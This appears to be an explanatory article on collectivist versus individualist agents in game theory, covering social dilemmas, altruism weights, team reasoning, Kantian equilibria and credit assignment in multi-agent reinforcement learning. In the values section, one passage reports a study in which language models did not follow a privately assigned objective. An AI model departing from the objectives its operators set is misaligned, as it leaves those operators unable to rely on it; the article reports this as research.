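# Collectivist and individualist agents: whether serving the group or serving oneself gives better collective outcomes

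## What makes an agent collectivist or individualist

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study cooperation using two idealised kinds of agent, collectivist and individualist. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Each agent receives a payoff, a number representing its reward in money, food or something else, which depends on the choices of all the agents. An individualist agent chooses what maximises its own payoff, while a collectivist agent chooses what maximises its group's payoff, by default the sum of all members' payoffs, including its own.

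Collectivists aim for the best group payoff, but they can fail to coordinate or lose out to members who do not share that aim. Self-interested agents, meanwhile, often have good reasons to cooperate. This raises three questions. Does serving the group lead to better outcomes for it? Can repeated dealings, reputations or enforceable contracts make individualists act so much like cooperators that the difference in motive stops mattering? And do real collectives, such as communes and collective farms, resemble the models closely enough for the answers to apply to them?

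### Two social dilemmas

The two types differ most sharply in a social dilemma. Under the classic definition, from *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), each individual receives more by defecting than by cooperating, no matter what the others do, but all are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The paper's examples of defection include polluting one's neighbours.

In the donation game, the simplest case, each of two players decides whether to pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known two-person social dilemma. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

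| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, which adds 2 to the pair's total. An individualist maximizes their own payoff and so defects, while a collectivist maximizes the total and so cooperates. Two collectivists get 2 each, and two individualists get nothing.

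The public goods game extends the same conflict to a larger group. Each of n players has one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor k and shared equally among all players, including those who kept their unit. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a player's payoff as the number of contributors times k/n, plus 1 if the player kept the unit. Take n = 4 and k = 2. If all four contribute, each gets 2. If nobody does, each gets 1. If only one player keeps the unit, that free rider gets 2.5 and the other three get 1.5 each. Each contributed unit becomes two, which are split four ways, so the contributor loses 0.5 and the other three gain 1.5 between them. The dilemma exists only when k is between 1 and n. If k is below 1, the pool shrinks, and if k is above n, even an individualist would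 contribute.

To predict what individualists will do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumed that players act on their own, without forming coalitions or talking to each other. In both games, universal defection is the only equilibrium. If all four players contribute to the public good, any one of them gains 0.5 by withdrawing. If nobody contributes, a player who starts contributing alone falls from 1 to 0.5. An equilibrium is stable in this sense but can still be bad for everyone in it. If each player's payoff is instead the group's total, the only equilibrium in both games is universal cooperation.

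Collectivists are defined by their goal, however, and do not always make the sacrifice. Willis and colleagues also study a game in which a disaster strikes unless enough players contribute. With four players, a threshold of two contributors and a benefit of 2 to everyone if the group reaches it, the total is 10 when exactly two contribute and 8 when all four do, because the extra contributions add no benefit. A collectivist who knew that two others had already contributed would therefore keep its unit.

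### Values, reasoning and rules

People use "collectivist" to describe an agent's values, its reasoning or the rules it lives under, and an agent can be collectivist in one of these senses but not the others.

The definition above concerns values, which researchers can vary directly by writing a different objective into a program, or try to vary by instruction. Willis and colleagues prompted language models to devise strategies under one of two attitudes, Collective (using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial") or Selfish (using words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested"). But an agent may not pursue the objective it is instructed to pursue. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a private objective and a choice between an action that benefited the group and one that sometimes gave the model a higher private payoff. Two of the models,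 Fable and Opus, ranked the payoffs without error. When the private objective favoured the selfish action, however, Fable took the group-serving one 97.9% of the time and Opus 46.3%. The researchers conclude that understanding the payoffs, following the assigned objective and being willing to cooperate are distinct properties.

How agents reason is separate from what they value, because agents can agree completely about what is good and still plan alone. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, but if one swerves to their left and the other to their right, they may still crash. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the general point that a central planner can treat a game with one common payoff as a single decision problem, but this leaves out which of several equally good joint plans each independent learner will pick. Team reasoning,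 in which each agent starts by asking "what should we do?", is one proposed remedy.

Rules can make self-interested people behave like collectivists. Nguyen and colleagues model an outside institution that spends money to raise each cooperator's payoff. In the donation game above, any reward worth more than 1 to the recipient makes cooperating the individualist's best choice. If cooperators receive all the money spent, the pair's total payoff minus the institution's spending is 4, the same as two collectivists would get without rewards. If half the money is lost on the way, the institution has to spend more than 2 per player, and the net total drops below 2. Everyone cooperates in both cases, so the level of cooperation alone is a poor measure of how well the group is doing.

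Most of the formal models vary agents' values and hold the rules fixed, whereas real institutions mostly change the rules and take people's values as given. A commune can pool the harvest, divide the income equally and decide who may leave. It may also choose or educate its members for commitment, but it cannot rewrite what they want as a programmer can. Results about changing values are therefore weak evidence about changing rules, and vice versa.

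"Collectivist" also has a philosophical sense. In *The Evolution of Individualistic Norms*, Ross (2012) distinguishes claims about what motivates people from claims about what justifies their values. Those he calls normative collectivists hold that clans, nations or classes may have valuable objectives that transcend the preferences of their members. A collectivist agent as defined here values only the sum of individuals' payoffs, which a normative individualist could accept.

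### The scale of social motives

Individualist and collectivist are two positions on a longer scale. *Should EA's be Superrational cooperators?*, an essay for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their resources), lists six kinds of agent by what each maximises or minimises. The donation game distinguishes some of these kinds of agent but not others.

| Motive | What the agent seeks | Choice in the donation game |
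|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | The most for the other | Cooperate |
| Cooperative (collectivist) | The largest sum | Cooperate |
| Individualist | The most for itself | Defect |
| Egalitarian | The smallest gap | Whatever the other does |
| Competitive | The largest lead over the other | Defect |
| Aggressive | The least for the other | Defect |

Psychologists measure most of this range as social value orientation, the weight a person gives to another's payoff relative to their own. In the usual test, a person chooses six times how to divide points between themselves and a stranger. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives the scoring rule, which is to average the points kept and the points given, subtract 50 from each average, and take the angle whose tangent is the "given" result divided by the "kept" result. An angle above 57.15° marks an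 altruist, 22.45° to 57.15° a cooperative person (often called "prosocial"), −12.04° to 22.45° an individualist, and anything lower a competitor.

In the test, the ideal altruist takes 50 points and gives the other person 100, the cooperator takes 85 and gives 85, the individualist takes 100 and gives 50, and the competitor takes 85 and gives 15. Compared with the cooperator, the altruist gives up 35 points so that the other person gains 15, and the total falls from 170 to 150. Altruism in this strict sense therefore differs from serving the group, because the altruist ignores its own points, which are part of the group's total.

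At the other end, the competitor gives up 15 points of its own to take 35 from someone else. An individualist would never do that, because it cares only about its own payoff and has no wish to harm others. If it gets 85 points either way, it has no preference between the other person getting 85 and getting 15. But in the donation game it acts just as a hostile agent would, so we can infer little about an agent's motive from a single defection.

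Self-interest includes future payoffs as well as immediate ones. As Nowak (2026) explains in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, a player who defects today may meet defection tomorrow. Suppose the donation game goes on for many rounds against a partner who begins by cooperating and then copies the player's last move. Constant defection earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while constant cooperation earns 2 every round and is ahead by the end of the second. A patient individualist will therefore cooperate with such a partner, at least until the end of the game is near.

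Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure*, gave the six-choice test to workers on an American online labour platform in six waves between 2015 and 2019, starting with 1,009 of them. Most were classified as individualist or cooperative, a few as competitive, and only one person, in one wave, as altruistic. The average angle was 23.86°, barely inside the cooperative band, with clusters near 10° and 35°. People's rank order was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.58 over four years. The stakes were tiny (100 points were worth half a dollar) and the sample was far from representative of humanity, but the result suggests that the theory's two agent types are idealised versions of the two most common human types.

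The scale is harder to interpret when a group has more than two members. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) both compare an agent's own reward with the average reward of all the others. If we read the angle as a pair of weights, an agent at 45° cares equally about its own payoff and that average. In the four-player public goods game, contributing lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the others' average by 0.5, so an agent the scale labels cooperative is indifferent to contributing. An agent that maximises the group's total payoff gives the others' average three times the weight of its own payoff, which puts it at about 72°, well inside the altruist band. The larger the group, the smaller the difference between serving the group and serving everyone else.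 *Should EA's be Superrational cooperators?* points out that the two are nearly the same for someone who cares about seven billion people.

### What counts as group welfare

In most of this literature, including the experiments of Willis and colleagues, group welfare is the sum of payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues subtract whatever an institution spends to obtain cooperation, which seems right whenever someone has to provide the money. But a sum doesn't show how payoffs are distributed. Alternatives are to reduce the total for inequality or to judge a group by its worst-off member, an approach philosophers associate with John Rawls.

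All of these measures rank universal cooperation above universal defection in both games, but they differ on the mixed cases. When one player in the donation game cooperates and the other defects, the total is 2, higher than the 0 from mutual defection, but the worse-off player gets −1 instead of 0. The gap between the two players is 4, so a fairness-weighted measure that deducts more than half a point for each point of gap also ranks mutual defection higher. Similarly, in the public goods game, a single contributor among three free riders raises the total from 4 to 5 but ends up with 0.5, less than the 1 each player has when nobody contributes.

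An agent that maximises the group's total will keep giving to a partner who never gives back, while an agent that prioritises the worst-off member, or gives enough weight to fairness, will stop. Both could reasonably be called collectivist. The human evidence doesn't settle which fits the term better, because a person who always chooses equal shares and a person who always chooses the largest joint total can both score about 37° on the six-choice test. Whether a lone collectivist among individualists helps its group therefore depends on how the group's outcome is measured, and no experiment can determine which measure to use.

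## Giving every agent the group's payoff

An agent can care about its group to any degree. Suppose it maximises its own payoff plus w times the payoff of each other member. This altruism weight, w, is 0 for an individualist, 1 for a collectivist, and above 1 for an agent that puts others ahead of itself. Changing w changes what the agent wants, and so what it does, but not the money or food at stake. In the donation game and the public goods game, a modest weight is enough to get the best result for the group. In other games, even a weight of 1 can leave the group badly off, because agents who want the same thing still have to work out what the others will do.

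### How much concern is enough

In the donation game, an agent with weight w counts cooperation as a loss of c and a gain of w × b, so cooperating is its best choice once w reaches c/b (at exactly c/b it is indifferent). With b = 3 and c = 1 the threshold is 1/3. The same ratio also sets how patient an individualist must be to cooperate in repeated play. At w = 1/2, the row player's own payoff plus half of the other player's comes to:

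| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 in both columns. An agent that cooperates with a defector still loses 1, but it accepts the loss because the other player's gain of 3 counts as 1.5.

Cooperation here therefore requires less than equal concern for the other player. Almeida (1999) illustrates this in *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing* with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the threshold is 1/2. Almeida writes weights as shares that add up to 1, so this threshold becomes a share of about 0.33 for the other player. Two players who each put 0.65 of the weight on themselves and 0.35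 on the other both cooperate and do as well as two perfectly impartial players would.

In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 and gets k/n back, while each of the n − 1 others gains k/n. Contributing pays, by the agent's own lights, when w × (n − 1) × k/n is at least 1 − k/n. Rearranging gives the threshold:

w = (n − k) / (k(n − 1))

With four players and a multiplier of 2, the threshold is 1/3. With 64 players, the contributor loses about 0.97, each of the 63 others gains about 0.03, and the threshold rises to about 0.49. It stays below 1/k, which is 0.5 here, for any group size. The multiplier matters more than group size. With four players, a multiplier of 3 lowers the threshold to 0.11, and a multiplier of 1.1 raises it to 0.88.

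This weight applies to each other player separately. On the earlier scale, which compares an agent's own payoff with the others' average, the weight needed in a group of 64 is 31.

More concern for others does not always make a group better off. Almeida calls a principle collectively irrational if a group whose members all follow it ends up worse off, by the principle's own standard, than if none of them did. Pure altruism can be collectively irrational, just as egoism can. Suppose two pure altruists do the point-division task from the previous section, each choosing between keeping 85 points while giving the other 85 and keeping 50 while giving 100. Both choose the second option and end up with 150 points each. If both had chosen the first, each would have had 170, which both would have preferred because each wants the other to have as many points as possible.

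In the donation game and the public goods game, each player's choice adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others choose. An agent that gives enough weight to the others' payoffs will therefore cooperate without having to predict what they will do. In many other situations, the effect of a choice depends on what the others choose.

### What equal concern leaves unsolved

The simplest is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating.

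| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players' interests are identical, and High-High is the best outcome for both. But Low-Low is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to High alone lowers both payoffs from 1 to 0. Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that no altruism weight can change this. Both players get the same payoff in every outcome, so adding w times the other's payoff only multiplies every payoff by 1 + w.

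A player should choose High if it thinks the other player will do so with a probability above 1/3. Standard game theory gives it no reason to think that, because the other player's choice depends on what that player expects the first to do. Gold and Colman reject the assumption that, with no information, the other player is equally likely to choose High or Low. If the other player is rational, it would make the same calculation and choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption.

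People have no such trouble. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, cites an experiment by Bardsley and colleagues in which 54 of 56 people chose High. So Hi-Lo is a puzzle about how to justify a choice that nearly everyone makes. It becomes a practical problem when the better option is less obvious or when a mistake costs more, as in this Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator suffers badly if the other player defects:

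| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −5, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −5 | 0, 0 |

The totals are 4 if both cooperate, −2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A collectivist will cooperate if it expects the other to, but defect if it expects defection, because cooperating alone would take the total from 0 to −2. Equal concern therefore turns the dilemma into a version of Hi-Lo, with a good equilibrium and a bad one. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) shows the same with a dilemma in which the average payoff is 8 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 5 when only one player defects. In the first game, an agent would cooperate whatever it expected only if it gave the other's payoff a weight of at least 5/3. Almeida likewise finds dilemmas in which agents are certain to cooperate only if they care more about others than about themselves.

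Equal concern can also leave agents unsure which of them should cooperate. Almeida changes his first example so that a lone defector gets 6 instead of 4. The total is now 7 when exactly one player defects, 6 when both cooperate and 4 when both defect. Each collectivist wants to do the opposite of the other, so if each expects the other to cooperate, both defect. Two players who each put 0.7 of the weight on the other's payoff always cooperate, so they reliably total 6, which is 1 less than the best outcome.

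The same difficulty arises in larger groups, such as the four-player threshold game from the previous section, in which two contributors secure a benefit of 2 for everyone.

| Contributors | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |

A contribution helps only if exactly one other player contributes. It then raises the total by 7 and the contributor's own payoff by 1. In every other case it lowers both by 1. An individualist and a collectivist who knew what the others were doing would therefore make the same choice. For both types, it is an equilibrium if exactly two players contribute or if nobody does.

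The weight matters when players are uncertain. An individualist contributes only if it thinks the chance that exactly one other player will contribute is above 1/2. For a collectivist, a chance above 1/8 is enough, since it stands to gain 8 for the group at a cost of 1. Suppose that the players can't talk and nothing distinguishes them, so each contributes independently with the same probability p. The chance that exactly one of the other three contributes is then 3p(1 − p)², which is at most 4/9. This is below 1/2, so individualists don't contribute, and the total is 4. Collectivists do best with p at about 0.77, which gives an expected total of about 8.6. They reach the threshold about 96% of the time, usually with more contributors than they need. If all four contribute, the total is 8. Language models told to serve their group also tend to contribute too much in such games.

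Concern for the group can thus raise the total from 4 to 8.6. To reach 10, the players need a way to decide which two will contribute, and no altruism weight provides one.

Talking would solve the problem, and agents with a common aim have more reason to believe each other. Gold and Colman describe a version of the Stag Hunt game by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Aumann argued that an individualist learns nothing from a promise to hunt the stag, because each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag whatever it intends to do itself. A collectivist who intended to hunt hares, however, would want its partner to hunt hares too, for a total of 14 instead of 8. It has no reason to mislead its partner, so the partner can believe its promise to hunt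 the stag.

### Asking what we should do

When agents can't talk, they may still succeed by reasoning differently. Two economists, Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, separately developed the theory of team reasoning. An agent who reasons in the usual way asks "what should I do, given what the others will probably do?" A team reasoner asks "what should we do?", finds the best combination of actions for the group, and carries out its own part. Gold and Sugden set this out as an argument with four premises:

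1. I am a member of a certain group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it, in the sense of treating it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge that every member wants to achieve that objective as fully as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that one particular combination of actions achieves it best.

I should therefore do my part of the combination that is best for the group. ("Common knowledge" means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) In Hi-Lo the best combination is High-High, so each player chooses High. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is mutual cooperation. The usual reasoning produces only conditional advice, such as "choose High if the other will", so each player's choice depends on the other's and neither can settle on an action. With team reasoning, each player can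 conclude "choose High" without that condition. For a group of one, team reasoning is the same as ordinary individual reasoning.

Gold and Sugden call this change a transformation of agency rather than a transformation of payoffs. An altruist has different goals from an egoist but still chooses alone, while a team reasoner evaluates whole combinations of actions.

The fourth premise limits where the theory applies. In the threshold game, six different pairs of contributors give the maximum total of 10, so no single combination is best, and Gold and Sugden leave open what a team reasoner should then do. A group whose members know each other's ages, for example, could break the tie by having the two oldest contribute. Players with nothing to tell them apart could only all contribute with the same probability, and the best such probability would give an expected total of 8.6.

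The second premise is also demanding, since people rarely know for certain that everyone else identifies with the group. Bacharach thought identification depends on how a person sees the situation. Someone facing a Prisoner's Dilemma may notice the common interest in mutual cooperation and see the game as a problem "for us", or notice the chance of a double-cross and see it as a problem "for me". He compared this to the drawing that some people see as a duck and others as a rabbit.

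Suppose each player independently has a probability q of being a team reasoner and otherwise defects. Team reasoners have to choose a plan without knowing whether their partner is one of them. In the dilemma where a lone cooperator gets −5, take the team's payoff to be the average of the two players' payoffs: 2 if both cooperate, −1 if one does and 0 if neither does. If the plan is for team reasoners to cooperate, both players cooperate with probability q² and exactly one does with probability 2q(1 − q). Averaged over all possible pairs, the team's expected payoff is:

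2q² − 2q(1 − q) = 2q(2q − 1)

A plan to defect gives a payoff of 0, so a plan to cooperate is better when q is above 1/2 and equally good when q is 1/2. Cooperating gives −0.16 at q = 0.4 and 0.96 at q = 0.8. A plan in which only one named player cooperates gives −q, which is never better than defecting.

Altruists who reason separately could still end up with the worse plan at q = 0.8. If each expects even a group-minded partner to defect, defecting is the best response, so both defect and confirm each other's expectations. Team reasoners avoid this because they compare the two plans directly and choose the better one.

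In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoff is 1 when only one player cooperates, and the plan to cooperate gives 2q, which is positive for any q above zero. Bacharach's team reasoner should therefore cooperate even when the other player will almost certainly defect. Gold and Colman note that this did not trouble Bacharach, because in his view a team reasoner cares about the team's payoff, but that it deeply concerns Sugden. In Sugden's version, people do their part only if they have reason to believe the others will do theirs, and the arrangement must give every member more than they could guarantee themselves alone.

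In Sugden's later work, any arrangement that benefits everyone in this way counts, even if a better one exists. Low-Low is then an acceptable solution to Hi-Lo, so the theory no longer explains why people choose High. Bacharach's version does explain it, but requires its followers to tolerate free riders whenever doing so raises the group's total. Bacharach's version describes a collectivist better if serving the group means maximising its total, and Sugden's does if it means taking part in a mutually beneficial scheme.

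### Choosing what everyone should choose

The economist John Roemer suggested a different approach, which requires no concern for others. Each player asks which action it would like everyone to take, itself included, and then takes that action. For games where all players are in the same position, *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) defines a simple Kantian equilibrium as an action that, when everyone takes it, gives each player at least as high a payoff as any other action everyone could take. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. A Kantian of this kind still has an individualist's goal, because it looks for the action that would be best for itself if everyone took it (*Peer-to-Peer Network*, 2023).

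Suppose two fishers share a lake. Each chooses how much to catch, and the more they catch in total, the less each unit is worth. A fisher who catches x earns x(12 − X), where X is the total catch. If the other fisher catches y, an individualist earns most by catching (12 − y)/2. If both do this, each catches 4 and earns 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. A Kantian fisher considers only the cases in which both catch the same amount, so it maximises x(12 − 2x) by catching 3. If both fishers are Kantian, each earns 3 × (12 − 6) = 18, and their combined 36 is the most the two can earn from the lake.

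The gap widens as more people fish. With eleven individualists on the same lake, each catches 1 and earns 1. Eleven Kantians each catch about 0.55 and earn about 3.3.

Altruism achieves the same result only when each fisher values the other's payoff as much as their own (w = 1). If both fishers have weight w and catch equal amounts, each catches 12/(3 + w), which is about 3.4 at w = 1/2 and 3 at w = 1. But at w = 1, any two catches that add up to 6 are an equilibrium, so the fishers may fail to coordinate. If each expects the other to take 2, each takes 4, and they overfish exactly as individualists would. Two Kantians avoid this problem because 3 is the only catch each would want both to choose. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) also finds Kantian cooperation more effective than altruism in a fishing game with a large number of fishers.

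Bharadwaj and colleagues turned the idea into a learning method for computer programs. Each program learns by trial and error but updates its estimates only after rounds in which every program happened to choose the same action, so it learns what each action is worth when everyone takes it. In a simulated fishery with up to 200 programs, the method sustained the fish stock and gave every program an equal catch, doing better than the methods they compared it with. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to defection. In the two-fisher example, an individualist facing a Kantian who catches 3 would catch 4.5 and earn 20.25, leaving the Kantian with 13.5.

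The Kantian question works less well when the group needs its members to do different things. In the threshold game, a player choosing between "everyone contributes" and "nobody contributes" prefers the first, so all four contribute and the total is 8. Letting players randomise raises this to 8.6 but not to 10. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is efficient (no other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off) only for games in which each player always gains, or always loses, when another player moves to a higher action. Their proof compares the equilibrium only with outcomes that involve no randomising.

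People in different positions also can't simply copy each other. An outcome passes Roemer's broader test if nobody would want everybody to scale their actions up or down by the same proportion. In the fishing example, catches of 2 and 4 pass, as do catches of 3 and 3, even though the unequal catches earn one fisher 12 and the other 24. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* notes that Roemer's equilibrium depends on the status quo, and here people who start with unequal shares may have no Kantian reason to change them.

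Team reasoning is more flexible, which *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) treats as a weakness. One can invent a team objective to justify any efficient outcome, so a theory that allows any objective rules out very little. This criticism is weaker once the objective is fixed as the sum of payoffs. In the threshold game, that objective rules out universal contribution because the total payoff would be 8 rather than 10. It doesn't decide between equally good plans, but it allows the group to adopt a plan in which two people contribute and two don't.

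### Telling team reasoning from altruism

Gold and Sugden cite a review that put the usual cooperation rate at 40 to 50 per cent in experiments where strangers play a Prisoner's Dilemma once for money. This is hard to explain by pure self-interest, but it doesn't show whether the cooperators were altruists or team reasoners. The obvious test is to make people feel more like a group and see whether they cooperate more. Gold explains that this doesn't settle the question either, because group feeling also makes people like each other more and expect more cooperation from each other, and either effect could explain the result.

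*Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) reports two experiments, one using lifelike stories and the other abstract games. Most players preferred the choices that team reasoning recommends. Sugden replied in *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* that the first experiment could not distinguish team reasoning from a general concern for others. Its games were "decomposable", meaning that each player's choice contributes separately to both players' payoffs, as in the donation game. A person with a high enough altruism weight cooperates in such a game without team reasoning. He thought the second experiment did support team reasoning over the theory that people play Nash equilibrium strategies, but that the most likely explanation was that some players used team reasoning and others used a few steps of individual reasoning.

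That alternative, known as cognitive hierarchy or level-k theory, assumes that the simplest players choose at random or pick whatever stands out. Players one level up choose the best response to them, and so on. In Hi-Lo, someone who expects a partner to choose at random gets 1 on average from High and 0.5 from Low, and so chooses High without considering the group. Coordination games like Hi-Lo rule out altruism as an explanation, because the players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, but they don't rule out level-k reasoning. And since nearly everyone already chooses High, a stronger sense of group identity can hardly raise the rate.

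Researchers have therefore made coordination harder. Gold reports a small pilot by Bacharach and Guerra in which the worse option had an eye-catching label, and the results modestly supported team reasoning. She also describes four experiments that added options or made the payoffs unequal. Their results were mixed, and she concludes that there were too few experiments to decide the matter.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, used games with three equilibria, two of which have the same structure, so players have no way to choose between them. Suppose those two pay each player 10 and the third pays each player 9. Players who aim for 10 will fail to coordinate half the time and average 5, so a team reasoner would choose the 9. Faillo and colleagues found that people were more likely to reason this way when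 the team's best option also gave more equal payoffs than the others, and less likely when the other options offered both players more, as the two 10s do here.

Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, studied this reasoning more directly by giving people an incentive to explain their choices to a teammate. When the payoffs were equal, team reasoning was important to successful coordination. When they were unequal, people more often reasoned about what the other side would do, and frequently failed to coordinate. These explanations are better evidence of how people think than their choices alone, although explaining a decision to a teammate might itself encourage people to think as a team.

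Other studies have looked at how close people feel to those they play with. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, had people rate how far they saw others as part of themselves, and found that group identification is related to success in games where players only have to match each other's choices. Altruism can't easily explain that, because a generous person is no better than a selfish one at guessing which option the other will pick. Attanasi, Hopfensitz and colleagues had people play coordination games with members of their own sports team, members of their sports club or students at their university. The smaller and more salient the group, the more often people made choices that benefited it. But people may well be more altruistic towards teammates than towards other students, so altruism could also explain this result.

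Together, the experiments provide fairly good evidence that some people use team reasoning when interests coincide and payoffs are equal. They provide much weaker evidence that team reasoning explains cooperation in social dilemmas, where altruism predicts the same behaviour.

### Does team reasoning assume what it explains?

Critics suspect that if a theory says people cooperate because they think of themselves as a team, it assumes the cooperation it is supposed to explain. The game theorist Ken Binmore dismissed arguments for cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma as "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In his view, a player's payoffs already include everything that influences their choice, so a rational player who would defect whether the other player cooperates or defects must defect. If real people cooperate, the payoffs in the table are not their actual payoffs, and the theorist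 should write down a different game.

Gold and Sugden accept this for players who see themselves as separate agents. But they say the payoffs represent what each player wants as an individual, and someone acting as a member of a pair may want something else. They also point out that Binmore's remedy fails in Hi-Lo, because Low-Low remains an equilibrium whatever concern for fairness, kindness or the other player's welfare one adds to the payoffs. This reply is strongest for pure coordination problems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Binmore can still say that cooperators have changed their goals. Gold and Sugden agree, but they regard the change of goals as part of a change in who is acting.

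Sugden's version faces a more specific charge of circularity. One of its premises is that members have reason to believe that the others endorse and act on the same kind of reasoning, so the reasoning appears among its own premises. Gold and Sugden answer by comparing team reasoning to an international treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies makes a real commitment, but it doesn't have to do anything until enough others have joined. A person can likewise adopt team reasoning now and act on it only when there is evidence that others have adopted it too. That evidence might be a public promise or long experience of a custom, such as strangers giving each other directions.

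The treaty example shows that the reasoning is coherent, but it doesn't show why anyone would sign. Gold and Colman doubt that any argument from self-interest or efficiency could show why, because judging whether it is better to think as "I" or as "we" already requires a goal, which must be either the individual's or the group's. Bacharach left the question to psychology and Sugden left it to individual choice, while the philosopher Donald Regan argued that morality requires people to cooperate with whoever else is willing. On all these accounts, team reasoning explains how people who already identify with a group can act well together, but something outside the theory has to explain why they identify with it.

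## Learning from a shared reward

The agents discussed so far knew how their choices affected everyone's payoffs, but many computer programs lack this information. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (its reward) after each one, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring higher rewards. To make a group of such programs collectivist, researchers usually give each one the group's total or average payoff as its reward. However, programs trained on this shared reward sometimes do worse for the group than programs with partly selfish rewards.

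### A correct but faint signal

Suppose each of 100 agents chooses at random between an action that adds 1 to the group's total and one that adds nothing. The total averages 50 and typically varies by about 5 in either direction. An agent that picks the helpful action raises the expected total by 1. Since the agents have equal and independent effects, each agent's choices explain 1% of the variance in the shared reward.

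An agent in this position needs about 400 rounds before the difference between its average rewards from the two actions is twice the typical error in measuring it. It needs 36 rounds in a group of 10 and 4(n − 1) in a group of n, so learning time grows roughly in proportion to group size. An agent rewarded only for its own contribution would know which action is better after trying each once. Giving everyone the average instead of the total doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. A commune that pays all its members equally dilutes their rewards in a similar way, though its members can also watch each other work.

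Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to a joint result. It gets harder when all the agents are learning at once. As Garrido-Merchán points out, an agent can treat the others as a fixed part of its surroundings only while their behaviour stays the same. If the other 99 agents improve just as one agent tries a useless action, that agent's reward rises and it may learn to repeat the action.

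*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) compared drones that learned from individual rewards with drones that learned from a shared one. The drones with individual rewards learned faster and performed better, though the gap was smaller when rewards were easy to obtain. The paper attributes the gap to credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each drone contributed to the reward, which it says becomes harder as the number of drones grows. Teams of language models can have the same difficulty. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), spreading credit evenly gives a decisive message the same weight as a routine one.

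### What a good reward needs

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) sets out two requirements for a reward that should lead separate learners to a good joint result.

Wolpert and Tumer give two requirements for an agent's reward. The first is alignment, and they call an aligned reward "factored". If one agent changes its action and everything else stays the same, its reward must rise whenever the group's payoff rises and fall whenever that payoff falls. The second is learnability, which means the reward must depend mainly on the agent's own action. They measure learnability by dividing the typical change in the reward when the agent's own action changes by the typical change when the other agents' actions change.

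A reward can meet one requirement and fail the other, as in a public goods game with 100 players and a multiplier of 2. A contributor gives up 1 and gets 0.02 back, and each other player gains 0.02. Suppose each player contributes at random half the time.

| Reward | Effect of contributing on the reward | Share of its variance due to the agent's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −0.98 | 96% |
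| Group total | +1 | 1% |

An agent that learns from its own payoff quickly learns to keep its unit, which is bad for the group. If it learns from the group's total payoff instead, it will learn to contribute, but this may take hundreds of rounds.

Agents pursuing their own rewards can lower the group's payoff even when those rewards add up to it. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of rush-hour drivers who are each rewarded for a quick journey, where the group's payoff is the sum of their rewards. Any change that makes every driver better off raises this sum. But drivers act separately, and each can save time by joining a crowded road even when this delays the others by more in total.

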